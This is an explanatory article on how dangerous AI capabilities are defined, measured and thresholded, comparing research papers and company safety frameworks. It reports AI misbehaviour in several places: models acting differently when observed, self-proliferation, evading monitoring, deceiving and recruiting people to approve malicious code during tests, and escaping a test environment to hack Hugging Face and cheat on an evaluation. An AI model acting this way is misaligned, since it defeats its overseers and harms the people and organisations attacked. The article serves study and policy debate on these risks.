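# Dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models: how they are defined and why experts disagree about when they appear

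## What is a dangerous capability in an AI model?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute substantially to very large-scale harm, either because a person misuses it or because the model acts against its developer's intentions. Breaking into computer systems is the usual example, and designing weapons is another. AI companies, governments and outside testers use the term when they decide how carefully to handle a new model.

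Much of the vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), and most of the terms are still in use, although testing has changed a great deal since then. Its twenty-one authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, wrote it when testing for dangerous capabilities had barely begun. A small group called ARC Evals had checked whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread copies of themselves, and OpenAI had looked at GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals.

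### Frontier models and the abilities nobody planned

The definition concerns general-purpose models, which can write, program, answer questions and operate software, rather than programs that do one job, such as ranking search results. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Shevlane and colleagues offered a loose two-part test. The model must come close to or exceed the average ability of the most capable existing models, and it must also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. They included the second condition because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. They conceded that "average" involves many judgement calls about which tests to count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed figure for size or computing power. The boundary moves as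 the technology progresses, so a model can fall behind the frontier while remaining just as able to cause harm.

An AI model learns its abilities from data rather than having them programmed one by one. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed very large amounts of text, images and other data to a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the output is wrong. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network picks up patterns that reduce its errors. Developers choose the data and the measure of success but not the full list of skills the model learns, and some skills go unnoticed for a while. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it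 perform significantly better.

In a more recent case, involving hacking, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" this model to attack software. The ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and it appeared abruptly. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

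The same improvements made Mythos Preview much better at repairing flaws. A hospital's security team and a gang of extortionists need much the same skill to find weak spots in the hospital's network, though they use it for very different purposes. Developers would like to remove only the harmful uses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), says that deleting a dangerous capability from a model has so far proved technically elusive and might damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

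### The 2023 definition

Shevlane and colleagues limited themselves to "extreme" risks, meaning harm that is very large even relative to how widely people use the model. They set the scale at roughly tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also counted severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a marked decline in the quality of public debate, or a broad loss of power by citizens and their governments. Investigators can count deaths and estimate costs, but it is much less clear how anyone would establish that public debate had declined enough to qualify.

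The paper lists nine capabilities that could contribute to harm on this scale.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, evade detection, plant subtle bugs in code |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect, impersonate a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and talk them into acts they would otherwise refuse |
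| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain and use political influence among many rivals |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make the people who build them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and behave differently in each |
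| Self-proliferation | Escape its local environment, earn money, rent computers and run further AI systems |

Most of these are useful for exerting influence or threatening security. Situational awareness is an exception because it harms nobody directly, but it would help a model with bad aims behave well when observed and differently elsewhere. The list omits generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though the paper acknowledges that these could matter too. Including long-horizon planning seems inconsistent with that omission, because planning is also a very general skill. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is probably more consistent, because it counts even ordinary scientific reasoning, coding and planning as "enabling" capabilities when a specific harmful scenario depends on them.

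Shevlane and colleagues called their 2023 list non-exhaustive, and later lists differ from it. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for safety risks, divides four domains into 30 dangerous capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still cites the 2023 paper, but its own list omits political strategy, which was on the earlier one. It includes cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and "unconstrained autonomy". It also describes the science of evaluating these abilities as not fully mature.

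### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, illustrates the difference with a bet. A model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options pay $10, $15 and $5. Any current frontier model has the capability to work that out, but which option it tends to pick depends on its propensities. A cautious model may take the certain $10 even though it can calculate that the second option pays more on average. Likewise, a model that can write a convincing lie has the capability for deception, regardless of how often it lies to its users.

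One clear success goes a long way towards proving that a model can do something, but to conclude that it will not do something, testers need assurance across a wide range of settings, including ones they did not think of. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says, when asked, that it does not object to being shut down. Its answer is poor evidence of how it would behave if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

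Testing has so far focused much more on capabilities than on propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of one coding model, gives propensities their own chapter on the grounds that unsafe tendencies can emerge without anyone teaching them, but it reports only one propensity test, which measures honesty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they look for sources of risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

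Shevlane and colleagues argue that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse, misalignment or both. This rule sets propensity aside, so the label can apply even if the model behaves well and its users are honest. To release such a model, a company would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Those measures may make the release acceptable without changing the model's underlying abilities.

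The rule matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download and alter. Outsiders can retrain such a model until it stops refusing requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends judging open-weight models by what a well-resourced actor could get them to do with further training. It also recommends treating them as having crossed a given threshold at a lower level of ability than models that stay on their owners' servers.

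### Misuse, misalignment and threat models

Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm that its developer does not want, such as helping a hacker attack a power station. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover biases learned in training as well as calculated deception.

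Misalignment can come from ordinary training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI system that faithfully follows human goals can also be used by people with terrible goals, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In 2026, OpenAI's models accidentally carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and test scores had already led the research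 group Epoch AI to expect this ability.

Analysts connect an ability to a harm by writing a threat model, which specifies who acts, with what resources and through which steps. For example, a criminal group with no skilled programmers that wants to cut off a city's electricity must choose a target, find a flaw, build an exploit, avoid detection and do damage that engineers cannot quickly reverse. For each step, the analyst notes what the group can already do and what an AI model would add, which researchers call uplift. The analyst needs this comparison to decide which abilities to test. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm before the company tracks an area of capability.

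The 2023 rule depends on threat models more than its wording suggests, because "suffice" does not specify how much help the model may have. Few models would qualify for a harm that involves laboratory work or physical access if they had to do everything alone, but a fairly weak model might qualify if the analyst may assume expert helpers and a large budget. The paper leans towards allowing some help, since its example of weapons acquisition is a model that could assemble a biological weapon "with human assistance". How much help to assume remains open, and this alone could lead two careful analysts to classify the same model differently. Threat models can also miss paths to harm that nobody has thought of, which Shevlane and colleagues list among the limitations of their approach.

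### Why capabilities combine

Extreme harm is difficult to cause, and even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail, as Shevlane and colleagues point out. These researchers expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities together. Hacking shows this on a small scale, because an attacker must both find a weakness in software and build an exploit for it, two steps that Epoch AI distinguishes.

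A model's weakest step can greatly affect its chance of completing a harmful plan. Suppose a plan has five independent steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at four steps and 10% of the time at the fifth will complete the plan in about 7% of attempts. If its success rate at the fifth step also rises to 90%, it will complete the plan in about 59% of attempts. That improvement raises the model's average score across the steps from 74% to 90% but makes it nine times as likely to complete the plan. An attacker who can retry a failed step will do better than these figures. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore directs particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, those whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen.

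A user, a hired worker, a software tool or a second AI system can supply what the model lacks. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The engineers set the goal and relied on the model for the expertise. In other cases, researchers wrote additional software around the model, known as a scaffold, and the model then turned flaws into exploits with no human involvement.

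Models can also try to recruit people. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (CBS News, 2026) describes models that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The 2023 table lists cyber-offence, deception and persuasion separately, but the models combined all three in a single attempt, for which they still needed a human's approval.

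### What the definition leaves out

Shevlane and colleagues excluded harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently. Shah and colleagues, who call such cases mistakes, give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The resulting blackout could be serious, but it comes from too little ability, and ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness are the natural way to look for that. Shah and colleagues also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. Their argument assumes that operators do this engineering before they put an AI agent in control.

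The other exclusion is structural risk, which depends heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. Changing one person's conduct or one system's safety controls would not prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues left it out because tests of a model reveal little about forces outside the model. That is a sound reason to keep structural risk out of a testing programme, but the exclusion fits less well with their own account of extreme harm, which includes the decline of public debate and citizens' loss of power. A single very persuasive model might cause these harms, but so might thousands of mediocre ones that companies deploy for profit. Bengio and colleagues describe a related possibility, "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so broadly for important decisions that human control weakens. That could happen with models that score low on all nine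 listed capabilities.

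## When is a useful ability dangerous enough to matter?

Almost any general skill could contribute to a disaster if misused. A model that translates technical documents could help a weapons programme as easily as a hospital, but that is a poor reason to restrict translation. Developers need a way to identify the abilities that change what an attacker can achieve.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno, was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington. It counts a skill as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint" on some believable route to harm. Musheno reserves "significantly dangerous" for skills that let more people cause the harm, or let attackers work much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less risk of discovery. By this test, a model's top score on a virology exam is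 weak evidence of danger until someone shows which constraint the knowledge weakens, and for whom.

### Uplift depends on who receives it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. In the simplest measurement, researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare the results. They can report the gain as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice matters when success is rare. A rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million is a fivefold uplift but adds only four successes per million attempts.

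Musheno compares an attacker's expertise, money, equipment and contacts to rungs of a ladder that must reach a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. Attackers start with different rungs, and a model can supply some of the missing ones. A novice who asks a model how centrifuges enrich uranium still lacks centrifuges and uranium. A state with nuclear scientists, factories and civilian reactors already has much of what it needs. Musheno cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could help such a state with centrifuge arrangements, simulated designs and procurement. Only the state's engineers get appreciably closer to a bomb, even though the novice may learn more from the model.

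The model also has to help with the step that normally stops attackers. A propagandist can use a model to produce large amounts of text but still needs an audience that trusts the source. In biology, someone with better instructions still has to grow the virus, and an expert team with a laboratory can do more with those instructions than a novice can. Hacking has fewer such obstacles because the whole operation can take place on computers. The same improvement in a model's knowledge could therefore add a lot of risk in hacking but very little in nuclear weapons.

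AI also gives defenders uplift. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to Musheno. A full estimate of risk would subtract such gains, but this is difficult because they may not reach the people who need them. For example, a large company can repair its software overnight while a small clinic runs the old version for years.

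### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Unlike uplift, which describes people's performance at a task, marginal risk describes harm in the world, so it also depends on how many people attempt the task and how well others defend themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines it as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and notes that developers choose different ones. The same model can look alarming or harmless depending on the baseline.

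| Baseline | What the comparison measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | Help compared with having no reference source | Credits the model with facts that anyone can look up |
| A search engine | What AI adds to ordinary research | Ignores the models people already use |
| Models from 2023 | What newer models add to older ones | Leaves out the risk the older models had already added |
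| Tools from 2021 | Nearly everything AI chatbots have added | Says little about the effect of withholding one more model |

The search-engine baseline corrected a weakness in early work on biological weapons, some of which had not compared models with the internet. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the baseline for its biological and chemical threshold at unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That was before ChatGPT's release, so help from earlier chatbots counts as part of the risk rather than part of the baseline. For AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what they could do in 2024.

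Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a fuller procedure for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first identifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences that do. The analyst next gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. The researchers applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but on its own it cannot show that open models have increased the risk to society.

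They also allow hypothetical baselines. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights might compare publishing them with offering the model only through the company's servers. The analyst then has to examine how well the company's safeguards work, because users can sometimes get around them. A comparison that assumes perfect safeguards will exaggerate the risk of publishing.

### An invented example

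Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt an attack that kills 10,000 people if it succeeds. A model's help raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.01% with ordinary tools to 0.05%. Expected deaths are the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the deaths from each success.

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by AI |
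|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.01% | 0.02 | 200 | 0 |
| AI without safeguards | 0.05% | 0.10 | 1,000 | 800 |
| AI with safeguards that remove 90% of the uplift | 0.014% | 0.028 | 280 | 80 |

The model adds an expected 800 deaths a year without safeguards, or 80 with them. These are averages over many possible years. Even without safeguards, about nine years in ten would have no successful attack.

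The last two columns correspond to different ways of judging risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, established safety-critical industries compare the risk before and after protective measures with a fixed standard of acceptable risk. In this example, those figures are 1,000 and 280. A company that considers only marginal risk would look at 800 and 80. A government might reasonably care about the 280, since it wants to prevent deaths whether or not they would have happened without AI.

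These results are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Nobody knows how many people plan to commit mass murder. If there are 20 attempts a year, the unprotected model adds 80 deaths a year, and if there are 2,000, it adds 8,000. If the gain in the chance of success is also uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction, the model could add anywhere from 8 to 80,000 deaths a year.

The inputs can also affect one another. A capable model might encourage attempts by people who would otherwise never have tried. If the number of attempts doubles to 400, the unprotected model adds 1,800 deaths instead of 800. With safeguards, it adds 360, more than four times the original estimate for the safeguarded model, even though the safeguards still remove 90% of each person's uplift.

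An average may also not show who benefits. The totals would be the same if 190 of the 200 attackers were novices with no chance of success, with or without AI, and the model raised the chances of the other ten, who were trained, from 0.2% to 1% each. In that case, a filter that blocked beginners' questions would not save any lives.

Waiting to see whether attacks happen would be a slow way to learn which estimate of the risk is right. With these numbers, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is about 82% with no AI and 37% with an unprotected model. Ten such years would favour the lower estimate by only a little more than two to one.

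The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting deaths. If the number of attempts stays fixed, a measure that removes 90% of the uplift removes 90% of the added deaths, whether there are 20 attackers or 2,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm to derive common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse, accounting for the routes to harm and the conditions of a model's release. For automated AI research, it uses the observed rate of AI progress instead, which seems sensible because faster research doesn't consist of separate attacks that can be counted.

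### Small increases that add up

Now suppose that the same rise in risk is spread over eight successive models, each adding 0.005 percentage points to the chance of success and 100 expected deaths a year. A company that compared each model only with the previous one might accept all eight, which together would add the same 800 expected deaths a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected.

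Several companies have written such comparisons into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Google DeepMind judged its thresholds relative to "widely available" models, while Meta's applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Taken literally, Meta's wording could exempt the second company to release a dangerous ability. The study also cites an opposing argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Withholding a model may also prevent little harm if an attacker can use an equivalent one.

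OpenAI tries to limit the problem with several conditions. It may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition offers little assurance alone, since the other developer's safeguards could be very weak. The condition on overall risk is more important, but how strict it is depends on what OpenAI considers a "meaningful" increase.

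A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids the drift, and a government deciding how much to spend on protection can use it to track how much models have added in total since then. But it doesn't show whether a company's decision to release one model will make any difference. For that, the company needs to know what the model adds to the ones already available.

### OpenAI's criteria for tracking an ability

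Before a company can estimate a model's risk, it has to decide which kinds of ability to examine. OpenAI closely follows three, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tests for them before major releases and prepares safeguards for the levels at which they become dangerous. OpenAI adds a capability to the list only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. When OpenAI announced the criteria, it said they identify what it should "prepare in advance", and that aim explains each of them.

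- **Plausible.** OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm. Without one, testers would not know which step to examine, and engineers would not know where to put a safeguard.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. A company cannot act on a threshold if it has no means of telling when a model has reached it.
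- **Severe.** The harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size.
- **Net new.** Existing tools, such as those available in 2021, must not already allow the same kind of attacker to cause the harm at the same scale and cost. This directs effort to the risks that AI changes.
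- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it. If damage builds slowly and people can reverse it, a company has time to notice and respond.

The fourth criterion is looser than its name suggests. An attack that criminals could already carry out for $10 million counts as new if AI cuts the cost to $10,000. Since AI makes many kinds of work cheaper, the severity requirement probably excludes more abilities than this one does.

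OpenAI's measure of severity also differs from the one Shevlane and colleagues used in 2023. Its bar for casualties is lower, but it leaves out social and political disruption. That omission matters for persuasion, which was on the 2023 list, because a model that swung an election might do enormous damage that would be hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It handles them through rules on political use and investigations of misuse.

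OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons off the list for other reasons. It cites physical barriers, including access to fissile material, and says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It places nuclear and radiological capabilities among its Research Categories, which it investigates but tracks less closely. The measurability criterion can therefore keep even a large danger off the main list because it is hard to study. The Research Categories partly make up for this, provided OpenAI continues to do the research.

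These criteria may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework and needed an approach that "extends beyond" it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing document dates from 2023.

### Does the danger belong to the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the 2024 study of open models, object to how companies look for danger inside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without specifying where and how people will use it.

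In phishing, a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to look at a document. Only the document or web page is malicious, and the criminal need not show either to the model. An honest colleague could send the same text, so a developer could not stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

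Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in biology and disinformation. Most of a terrorist's biology questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later, which training a model never to state a falsehood would not prevent. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts did 50 times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

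Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. For example, email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Traditional safety engineering also supports their emphasis on where and how a system is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models more often considers factors beyond any specific use, such as whether a model could evade human control.

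The 2024 study of open models found that the risk they added depended on how they were used. At the time, they added little risk when used to automate the search for software flaws, because defenders could use the same tools and already had several layers of protection. The study found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt an open model to depict a specific person, non-experts could then run the adapted model, and people had already been harmed.

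The low estimate for cybersecurity is now dated, however. The researchers explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview's 181 working Firefox exploits make the last assumption much harder to rely on. So does OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Neither model is open, so these results do not directly overturn a finding about open models in early 2024, but they show that an estimate of marginal risk can quickly become outdated when it depends on current abilities.

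### The case for testing before the use is known

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it can see what people will do with it. For open-weight models, that decision is close to irreversible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer cannot revoke existing copies and, by default, does not observe how people use them. By the time the developer learned the setting in which people were using such a model, it would have lost most of its control over the model.

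Tests of ability are useful at that stage because ability limits the help a model can give. A model that cannot write a working exploit, for example, will not produce one for any user or in any setting, although better tools or further training might change that. Such a test does not measure the probability of harm, but defenders can use it to identify which kinds of harm they need to prepare for. Negative results need more caution, and OpenAI treats what any single attempt draws out of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get from it.

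Some harm also happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during one of its own evaluations, its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No customer had misused the models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applied less strongly to other failures, so the incident does not refute it. Still, the incident means a developer needs some idea of a model's abilities before it can safely run even an ordinary test.

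The disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want testing to continue, but they want testers to warn early of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as using a model to automate an entire cyberattack, so that others can strengthen their defences. They also want outside organisations to lead the work. A developer that builds the most powerful hacking system it can, purely as a test, may discover a danger it cannot remove, which gives it a reason not to search thoroughly.

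Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protective measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it. A correction in the essay itself, about intimate images, offers a good way to choose between them. A model cannot tell whether the person in a picture consented, so it can prevent abuse only by refusing all such images. Many developers accept that restriction, but hardly any would accept a model that refused to write emails. Refusals therefore work best when they block few harmless requests, or only unimportant ones. Hacking is harder because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers, so controlling who has access may work better than refusing everyone.

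Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a test cannot certify a model as safe for every use, and nobody can turn a score into expected deaths without guesses like those in the invented example. Their objection is most convincing for phishing and propaganda, where the model's contribution looks innocent and other people or systems do the damage. It is much weaker for hacking, where a model can now carry out most of an attack by itself. For hacking, a test result is enough to justify stronger security around the model before anyone has identified a likely attacker.

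## Where do companies and laws draw the line?

After deciding which abilities matter, a developer or legislature has to set thresholds, the levels at which someone must act, for example by adding safeguards, notifying a regulator or halting work on a model. Some thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model, while others are based on what the model can do or how much risk it may create.

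### Compute, capability and risk

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of adjustable connections in the network by the number of text fragments it learns from, then by six. By this rule of thumb, training a network with 100 billion connections on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on another 5 trillion fragments would exceed the threshold.

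A company can work out how many operations training will take before it starts, and an auditor can check the figure against hardware records. A limit based on this figure also exempts small firms, which cannot afford that much computing. But the figure is a poor guide to danger, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. Suppose efficiency triples every year, a rate that Anthropic uses as an illustration in its safety policy. An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three, which would put it below a fixed limit of 10²⁵. Developers can also make models more capable without adding much to the total, by training a small model on a large one's answers or giving a finished model better tools.

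A capability threshold describes something a model can do, usually for a particular kind of person. It ties a safeguard to the ability that makes the safeguard necessary, and testers can look for that ability before anyone gets hurt. Problems usually come from the wording. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and two careful teams could disagree about whether the same results meet it. A capability threshold also doesn't cover who can use the model or how well its safeguards work.

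A risk threshold might require that a model have less than one chance in 10,000 a year of contributing to an incident that kills 1,000 people. This is closer to what the public cares about. A very capable model with excellent safeguards could meet the limit, while a weaker model with none could fail it. But there is no long record of such incidents to calculate the chance from. Estimates can differ ten-thousandfold, as in the invented example of the 200 attackers, and a company can pick the assumptions that favour release.

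Most rules combine these approaches. They use compute to decide which developers to cover, capability to decide which models need stronger safeguards, and a judgement about the remaining risk to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The compute limits are exact numbers, and several companies and legislatures also put a number on the harm they fear, in deaths or dollars. But they rarely say how likely that harm must be to make a model unacceptable.

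### How four companies define their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, and Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025.

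| Framework | Abilities it covers | Levels | What crossing a level triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | High: stronger security and, in most categories, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
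| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Four separate thresholds with no common scale | Planned safeguards, and a published account of the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment, on an exploratory basis | "Critical Capability Levels", one or two in each area | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety argument before release | Internal councils |
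| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity | Moderate, High and Critical risk | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: development stops | Senior leaders |

OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with "no ready precedent". For example, criminals already scramble hospitals' files and demand money to restore them. A model that let far more criminals do this would point towards High, while one that devised a new kind of attack, against which hospitals had no defence, would point towards Critical. The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, but OpenAI removed them because they had played no part in its decisions.

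The requirements at High depend on the category. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. For cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against the model itself before large-scale use inside the company, because a skilled hacking model might get around the controls OpenAI uses to monitor it. Reaching Critical in any of the three categories requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI sets that standard itself, how much protection the halt gives depends on how demanding the standard is.

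In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, but eleven days later it still described the update as future work. It confirmed the designation in September. OpenAI took precautions, including pausing one kind of training for two weeks, but it had to work out much of its response after the model existed, which the framework was meant to avoid.

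At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. That person can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

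Anthropic has four separate thresholds with no common scale, and one of them depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. That threshold, for misaligned AI, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. An unchanged model could cross it if a company gave the model more access. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where it will be used.

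Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. It runs early-warning tests so that it can prepare before a model reaches a level. Before releasing a model that has reached one, its staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for an internal body to review. The 2025 version of the policy extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research. The first model to speed up AI research might never be released to the public, so a rule that applied only at release could come too late.

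Meta's levels describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so good safeguards can move a model from High to Moderate. At OpenAI, a model with High capability keeps that label however good its safeguards are. A Meta model rated Moderate and an OpenAI model rated High could therefore be equally capable and well protected. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

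### Two disagreements about what belongs on the list

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyber attacks, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have one that does. The omission is surprising given how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can hack. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. One likely reason is that Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it is less obvious that hacking alone could cause them. The company says it handles other risks through its usage policy and other work.

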